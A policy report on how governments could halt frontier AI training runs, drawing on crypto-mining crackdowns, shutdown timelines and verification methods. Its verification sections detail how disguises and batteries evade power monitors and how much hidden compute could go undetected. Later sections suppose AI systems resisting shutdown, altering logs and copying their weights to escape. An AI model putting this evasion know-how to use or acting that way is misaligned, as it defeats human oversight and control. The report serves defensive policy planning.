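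The center relies on pools that have agreed to share data. A pool can see the internet address from which each miner connects, and the address usually indicates a country. The pools add up the hash rate by country and report monthly totals, which go back to September 2019 (Neumueller 2022). Miners can hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), which substitutes an address in another country. The center's data show Germany with 3% of the world's mining and Ireland with 2%, although it knows of no significant mining in either country. The totals also omit pools that don't take part.

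The worldwide hash rate is therefore much more reliable than any country's share. The center believes VPNs normally distort its country figures only moderately, because a distant connection slows a miner down and reduces its income somewhat. But a ban gives miners a strong reason to accept that loss, so the country figures are least reliable during a ban, when a government would most want to use them.

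Some Chinese provinces looked for miners themselves. In 2021 Jiangsu identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, which together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Forkast.News. About a fifth belonged to public institutions, Bloomberg (2021) reports. On average, each address accounted for

260,000 ÷ 24 ÷ 4,502 ≈ 2.4 kilowatts,

about the demand of a single mining machine. In 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization required data center operators to check their own sites for mining and sign a pledge not to take part. It threatened those that broke the pledge with higher electricity prices and damage to their official credit records.

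These measures did not end mining in China. At the end of October 2025, China had about 14% of the world's hash rate, the third-largest share, according to an industry estimate in a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025). Another firm put the figure at 15% to 20%, according to LexisNexis (2025). The world total was then around 1,000 exahashes, so even 14% was about 140, more than the world total of 121 in August 2021. Newer machines make far more guesses for the same electricity, so the power that miners had to hide grew much less than their hash rate. Industry sources cited in The Energy Mag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) name Xinjiang as the most likely location, but the public data don't give locations within China.

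### Crackdowns in other countries

Other governments have tried different methods on a smaller scale.

| Country and period | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, October 2021 to January 2022 | Higher taxes and action against unregistered miners, amid power cuts | Hash rate fell 9%, from 27.31 to 24.79 exahashes |
| Iran, August 2021 to January 2022 | Restrictions prompted by an unreliable power supply | Hash rate fell 94%, from 3.75 to 0.23 exahashes |
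| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | Raids by police and the national utility | 75,578 machines seized and 629 people arrested, but illegal mining continues |

In Kazakhstan, repeated power failures and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop for a time, so the 9% fall doesn't measure the effect of the government's rules alone. The much larger fall in Iran may be overstated, because the data come from the same pools and Iranian miners could have used VPNs to hide their location, as Chinese miners did.

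Malaysia's campaign is easier to assess because officials counted the machines they seized. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the 75,000 machines came from 3,049 raids, or about 25 per raid. The article also cites an estimate of about 14,000 illegal sites over five years. Even if every raid hit a different site, officials reached only about one in five. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor arrested three men and seized 71 machines from four premises, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

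Utilities often find illegal mines because the miners steal electricity. In Turkey, a power company traced stolen electricity to a shack that looked like a repair shop, where a mine was using as much power as 240 homes (TRT Haber, *240 ev kadar elektrik tüketen barakadan kripto madeni çıktı*). A grid company and police in Russia's Vladimir region found unauthorized mining in June 2026, Interfax (2026) reports.

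### The halted survey of American miners

The US government ran into legal trouble merely for asking miners how much electricity they used. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency that collects energy statistics, had already identified 137 mines from company reports, news articles and other sources. It had capacity figures for 101 of them, which together could draw 10,275 megawatts. To get better data, it obtained emergency approval on January 26, 2024 for a mandatory monthly survey. The survey covered 82 companies (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*).

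The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association called the Texas Blockchain Council sued on February 22, the day before the first answers were due. Baker McKenzie (2024) reports that a judge issued a temporary restraining order one day later. The EIA had justified the emergency partly on the grounds that mining might strain the grid in cold weather. The plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first customers to cut their demand when electricity is short.

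The EIA withdrew the emergency survey on February 26, according to the *Supplemental Declaration by Joseph DeCarolis* (2024), filed by the agency's head. In a settlement on March 1, it agreed to destroy the answers it had received. It could still have run the survey under the ordinary procedure, which requires two rounds of public comment totaling at least 90 days. As of April 2026 it had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

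The agency has since begun three pilot studies of data centers, launched in March 2026 and involving 196 companies, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, but the agency plans a mandatory survey later. An official who needed a list of clusters in an emergency could hardly wait 90 days for it, so the government would have to collect the information beforehand.

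### How a mine differs from an AI cluster

| | Cryptocurrency mine | Frontier training cluster | Servers running one copy of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of site | From one machine to about 100,000 | About 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example | Two servers in the earlier example |
| Moving the hardware | Easy, often in shipping containers | Slow, with about 1,400 heavy racks | Easy |
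| Links between machines | Slow internet connection is enough | Over 100 gigabits a second | Fast links within each copy only |
| Number of owners | Thousands | A few developers and cloud providers | Potentially anyone with the weights |
| Hiding the power use | Easy for a small mine | Very hard | Easy |
| Dependence on the grid | Usually high, though some mines buy directly from power plants | Varies with backup power and on-site generation | Low, since a small generator is enough |
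| Value of a saved state | None | Up to the cost of the whole run | The full value of the model |

The largest mines are comparable in size to AI data centers. The EIA describes two mines in Rockdale, Texas, that can each require up to 500 megawatts, more than twice what the example training cluster needs. But miners can divide a large mine into hundreds of small ones without losing computing power, because each machine guesses independently. The mining traffic in Jiangsu was only 136.77 megabits a second, or about 30 kilobits for each address. The minimum link speed in SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster is more than three million times that per-address figure. Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid* describes a mine of 300 GPUs that used a satellite link, a connection far too slow for ordinary synchronized training across distant sites.

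Guesses don't build on one another, so a miner whose machines lose power loses only the income they would have earned while off. Miners have no checkpoint that officials could lock up, and they can start again anywhere with electricity and an internet connection. Moving mining machines abroad takes weeks or months, while a developer that kept a copy of its checkpoint could send it to another suitable cluster within hours. Without such a cluster, the developer might have to wait longer than the miners to resume.

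### Which lessons carry over

A frontier training cluster is more like Sichuan's 26 registered mines than the small sites that survived, because it's large and the local utility or gas supplier usually knows where it is. Sichuan's crackdown shows that officials can cut off power to such sites within two days if they already have a list of them and the power companies obey. It also suggests that preparation matters, since the energy bureau had asked the power companies about their mining customers before it issued the order.

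That speed isn't a good estimate for the United States. The Chinese government gave orders to state-owned power companies, whereas an American utility or developer could ask a court to intervene, as the miners did over a questionnaire. Cutting grid power also works less well against data centers with backup power. But American officials would have far fewer sites to deal with than the Chinese authorities did.

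BTC.top's move to Sichuan shows the risk of stopping training at one site or in one state at a time, since a developer with several clusters could also shift its work elsewhere. A national order could similarly encourage it to use clusters abroad. Sichuan's treatment of registered mines suggests that reporting rules could discourage openness. If companies believe that registering makes them the first targets of a shutdown, they have a reason to disclose as little as they can.

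Officials stopping AI training would have no equivalent of the hash rate. Bitcoin miners publish results every 10 minutes, which reveals how much computing they are doing, while an AI developer publishes nothing about a training run until it releases the model. Measurements of electricity use might show that a known cluster had stopped training, but not whether the same work had resumed at a site officials didn't know about. The Chinese data had a similar gap, because the worldwide hash rate didn't show where mining was recovering.

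For small-scale serving, the experience of covert mining is more relevant and less encouraging. The Congressional Research Service describes a recent mining machine that draws about 3.3 kilowatts. At that rate, the average Malaysian raid found about

25 × 3.3 ≈ 82 kilowatts

of equipment, roughly three times what the two servers in the earlier example need. Those servers would also be harder to find than a mine of the same size. Their owner could pay the electricity bill, so the utility wouldn't notice a theft, and they wouldn't need to contact a mining pool whose addresses officials could watch for.

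However, running an unreleased model requires its weights, whereas anyone can buy a mining machine and start work. Officials who secured the weights early could prevent most covert use without searching thousands of buildings. If copies had already spread, officials would face much the same task as the Malaysian police, with fewer clues.

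## Using the measures together and checking that the stop holds

A government facing a reluctant developer would probably need to combine several measures. Taking them in the wrong order could let copies of the model escape or leave inspectors unable to confirm that the run had ended.

### Why the order of steps matters

A developer that learns of an order before anyone has blocked outbound transfers could send out the two-terabyte weights from the earlier example in 27 minutes. Officials should therefore limit the network first and lock the storage as soon as the job has written its last checkpoint.

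Cutting the power first can shut down the cameras, network monitors and access logging that inspectors rely on. A meter on the grid connection would read zero while generators kept the accelerators running, so officials might wrongly conclude that the run had ended. Officials should copy the scheduler's records and place their own meters between the backup power and the racks before anyone cuts the power.

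If a run spans two sites and officials stop it at one, the engineers at the other will soon notice. In a synchronized run, the accelerators at the second site stall within one step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest runs. Officials would have to act at both sites within minutes of each other.

### A willing developer with two sites

Suppose the developer in the earlier example splits its 100,000 accelerators equally between a site it rents from a cloud provider and a site it owns. Both sites store recent checkpoints, and the government orders a pause. The times below are in hours and minutes from when the written order arrives.

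| Time | What happens | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The order reaches the developer and the cloud provider | Assumption |
| By 0:30 | Network engineers block large outbound transfers at both sites | Estimate |
| By 2:00 | Lawyers read the order, and managers find engineers with access to the scheduler | Estimate; Anthropic took about four and a half hours to carry out the whole June 2026 order |
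| 2:00 to 2:15 | An engineer cancels the job, which finishes its step and saves a last checkpoint | Evidence for each stage, but no published timing of a complete shutdown |
| By 3:00 | Staff restart the machines to clear their memory and lock the checkpoints | Estimate |
| By 12:00 | Inspectors reach both sites, examine the scheduler's records and fit seals | Estimate |
| Day 2 onward | Staff search for older checkpoints and other copies | No evidence on how long this takes |

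People account for most of the delay before the run ends. If the developer took as long as Anthropic did in June, the accelerators would run for another two and a quarter hours and use 225,000 more accelerator-hours, less than 0.1% of the run's total. The search for copies is likely to take much longer than the shutdown.

### An unwilling developer

Now suppose officials expect the developer to refuse. They prepare in secret and get court orders against the cloud provider and the operator of the owned site. They serve both orders at the same time, with officers already at the site's gate.

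| Time | What happens | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0:00 | Officials collect evidence and go to a judge | A judge can act the same day; Microsoft investigated the Rustock network for a year before suing |
| 0:00 | Officials serve the orders at both sites | Assumption |
| By 0:30 | The provider blocks outbound transfers, and engineers unplug the owned site's outside cables | Estimate; a carrier disconnected McColo within an hour in 2008 |
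| By 1:30 | The provider's managers approve the shutdown and its staff stop the rented machines | Estimate |
| 1:00 to 5:00 | At the owned site, an engineer cancels the job or staff open the breakers behind the backup power | Estimate |
| By 24:00 | Officers seal the racks and secure the storage | Estimate |
| Following weeks | The developer asks courts to lift the order | Evidence: first rulings took 17 and 28 days in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though a judge can act in a day |

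The estimate for the owned site assumes 15 to 50 large backup units, each with its own breaker. If two crews each need ten minutes per breaker, the work takes between 75 minutes and a little over four hours.

Disconnecting the sites at 0:30 also separates the two halves of the run. A conventional run would stall then, but newer software might let the owned site continue alone until 5:00. That would add at most 225,000 accelerator-hours, again a tiny part of the run.

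The first half hour is more dangerous. A 10-gigabit link can carry 2.25 terabytes in that time, which is enough for one copy of the weights but only about a sixth of a full checkpoint. Officials could reduce the risk by having the provider block transfers before anyone at the developer hears of the order, but not at a site where the developer's own staff run the network.

The schedule also depends on someone at the owned site being willing to help. If everyone refuses, officers have to bring in outside engineers, which might take a day or more. If officers can't get inside, they could block fuel deliveries and ask the utility to cut the power, but a site with two days of diesel could then keep running into the third day. That estimate is based on the size of the tanks, and no one has tried cutting off a training cluster this way.

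### Checking a complete stop

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance checking into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that AI chips are being used as declared and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centers.

A complete stop makes inspectors' work at known sites much simpler, because the racks should be idle. Where inspectors can't be sure what chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose powering the chips off and checking continuously that they stay off. An inspector living near the site could examine the seals on cabinets and switches every day, while cameras and a power meter would reveal a restart between visits. The network should also carry almost no traffic. An operator would have to defeat all of these checks at once to resume the run unnoticed.

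*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The main drawbacks are that inspections take up inspectors' time and leave hardware idle.

### Checking a partial stop

An order that halts training but lets the same site serve customers is much harder to check. A meter could detect the rhythm of training, but a developer might disguise it. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a monitor flagged 68% of runs that used one extreme disguise within an hour and all of them within six hours. Against the most effective disguise, it flagged 44% within an hour and 75% within six. Longer monitoring would not have helped with 25 of the 200 runs that used this second disguise.

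A large battery could smooth out the rhythm before it reaches the meter. In that case, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting another meter between the battery and the accelerators, or on the battery itself, since the battery's charging would follow the same rhythm.

Inspectors might instead try to work out how much computation had taken place from the total energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a reading could miss. Let *h* be the share of a machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy for each operation in that work lies somewhere between *r*<sub>low</sub> and *r*<sub>high</sub>, and the cheapest hidden operation uses *r*<sub>hidden</sub>. Considering energy alone, the hidden work, as a share of capacity, can be as large as

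*h* × (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + *s*,

where *s* is the slack from uncertainty about cooling, idle power and other overhead. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 accelerators gave a worst-case limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The limit exceeds 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. A schedule designed to evade the meter could hide work equal to at least 0.41 of declared capacity. With the most extra access considered, including the ability to rerun the declared work, inspectors could reduce the limit to 0.059 of declared capacity.

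If those figures applied to the example cluster, 0.41 would equal 41,000 accelerators working at full speed. At the theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could repeat the 10²⁷-operation run in

10²⁷ ÷ (41,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 140 days.

At 0.059, the same work would take about 2.7 years. A power meter alone is therefore a weak check on a busy site. When a site has stopped completely, *h* is zero and any hidden work must fit within the overhead.

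Comparing power readings with recordings of permitted work is more sensitive, but inspectors have to trust the recordings. In Kimpson's experiment, the alarm threshold was set using 28 minutes of recordings, and adding about 90 seconds of training to them was enough to hide a run that shared an accelerator with permitted work. Inspectors can test a monitor by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. This test exposes some faulty recordings, but it would not have exposed the ones in Kimpson's experiment.

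Network taps could provide separate evidence of whether the data passing between accelerators matches the work the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to add the taps to existing clusters, but engineers still have to develop suitable devices and ways to analyze the data.

Interviews and whistleblower channels need little new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so they are better suited to finding a large training run than a small team using a few servers.

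Inspections of known sites can't rule out a hidden one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. Even that strict limit would allow the two servers in the earlier example, which together have 16 H100s and could run a one-terabyte model.

### How ready the methods are

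In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the technology was for many of these measures. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Periodic inspections of data centers | High |
| Continuous monitoring by inspectors or cameras | High |
| Controls at the data center, such as shutdown switches and limits on links between chips | High |
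| Whistleblower channels | High |
| Gathering AI chips in a few registered data centers | Medium |
| Security for model weights | Medium |
| Monitoring or restrictions built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring or restrictions through software | Low |
| Monitoring or restrictions on personal computers | Low |

Barnett and colleagues call the ratings preliminary. The ratings cover only technology, so a high rating doesn't mean the government has trained inspectors or the legal power to send them.

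The high rating for controls at the data center also seems generous for one of them, using outside measurements to identify what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that operators could probably get around the sensors until the technology improved substantially. Experiments in 2026 were encouraging, but they used single accelerators or simulated data centers. "Medium" would be a fairer rating for sensors that have to distinguish training from serving, while seals and inspectors deserve their high rating.

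Controls built into chips could eventually reduce the need for inspectors. One proposal would give each chip a license that expires, so a government could halt a cluster by declining to renew its licenses. This would not work on the millions of chips already in use that lack this feature.

### Preparedness studies and exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario that RAND held over two months in 2025 with current and former US officials. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

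The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. No one knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted to deter it, but stopping a rogue AI would require China's cooperation. They identified some steps that made sense in either case, including isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything at once, but they judged the government's ability to do so poor. They also concluded that the country had neither a plan nor the means for such a shutdown.

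The findings are a useful list of what experienced people thought was missing, but they don't show how long a stop would take. Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled most of the rest. RAND looked for participants in government, universities and research organizations, so the exercises did not test whether a developer's engineers or a cloud provider could carry out the instructions. The scenario also involved agents that had already spread, which are much harder to deal with than a training run.

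Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied the procedures for such an emergency in a separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and developers' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate a problem. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practice them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. An exercise based on the two-site scenario could test all of this, especially if the people who hold the relevant passwords and keys took part.

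China has also begun planning for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### When the system resists or has spread

A model in pre-training normally has no tools for resisting a shutdown. The risk of resistance is greater in reinforcement learning, where the model may be able to run programs, and greater still when a developer uses a finished model as an agent with access to the developer's systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists actions to avoid shutdown among seven possible warning signs that people are losing control of a system.

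If such a system remains on known machines, people can still stop it. But they shouldn't rely on software it can reach, because it may have altered the logs or may be able to read the engineers' messages. They would need telephone numbers on paper, physical switches, and meters separate from the data center's network. Some players in the RAND exercises wanted shutdown switches built into the equipment and secure ways to communicate.

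A system that can copy its weights to other machines may escape while people are still deciding what to do. In the willing developer's schedule, the run ends after two and a quarter hours, long enough to send five copies of the example weights if nobody has blocked transfers. Colgan and colleagues conclude that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

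Officials might still contain a few copies at other data centers by tracing their internet addresses and asking each operator to stop them. Barnett and colleagues also suggest stricter identity checks at cloud providers and financial services, to make it harder for the system to rent machines. The measures in the two schedules stop working once copies run on personal computers in many countries, or in places where no cooperating government can reach them.

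The remaining proposals are extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the global internet, deploying specialized AI to fight the rogue system, and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, payments and the communications needed to coordinate a response.

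*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, where a shutdown plan would be useless, it recommends investing beforehand in making society harder for an AI to attack.

### Costs and the risk of abuse

Stopping a run can also harm people outside the company. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organizations need plans for one. A pause limited to training would spare most of them this disruption for a while, but they might wait longer for better models. IFP, an American research organization, notes that slowing AI progress could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. If automated AI research became too dangerous, IFP would encourage developers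 to move computing and staff to other work, such as wider use of existing models. The example cluster would then remain useful, but inspectors would have to check a partial stop, which is harder than checking a full one.

A country that stops alone may also fall behind. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Its headline quotes the argument that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overtake Britain anyway. That argument is weaker for the United States, where most frontier developers are based, although American officials have similar worries about China.

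A government could also misuse a standing power to stop AI for political ends. It might halt a critic's training run on a vague claim of danger, or threaten to do so to win concessions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this concern more than theoretical. Players in two of the RAND exercises raised civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in many products.

The draft treaty acknowledges that governments could misuse its chip tracking and monitoring, but argues that without restrictions, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely. The treaty also proposes safeguards that are useful whether or not superintelligence is likely, including narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by several countries.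 Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses the monitoring technology.

Barnett and colleagues add that controlling a dangerous system after its release would require much more intrusive measures than overseeing a few large data centers beforehand. This is a good argument for limiting the power to large clusters, but a government could still misuse that power against the companies that own them.

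Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that refineries and chemical plants routinely have systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. These systems are a good model for an emergency switch that a developer operates at its own site. They are a weaker precedent for giving a government remote control over many companies' computers, because an attacker who took over the remote control system could shut down all of those computers at once.

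Neither schedule needs a remote switch of that kind. Engineers use existing schedulers, cloud controls and breakers, and officials supply an order and people to check the result. This is slower than a remote switch, but an attacker would have to deceive people at several organizations. The main weakness would be a forged order, especially one made by telephone during a real emergency. Companies could reduce that risk by calling back on a number agreed on in advance.

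Requiring several approvals protects against abuse but can delay an urgent stop. One compromise would let a single senior official order a pause of a day or two and require a judge's approval to extend it. A mistaken pause of that length would cost the developer in the example about $5 million to $10 million in idle hardware, and the developer could then resume training from the last checkpoint.
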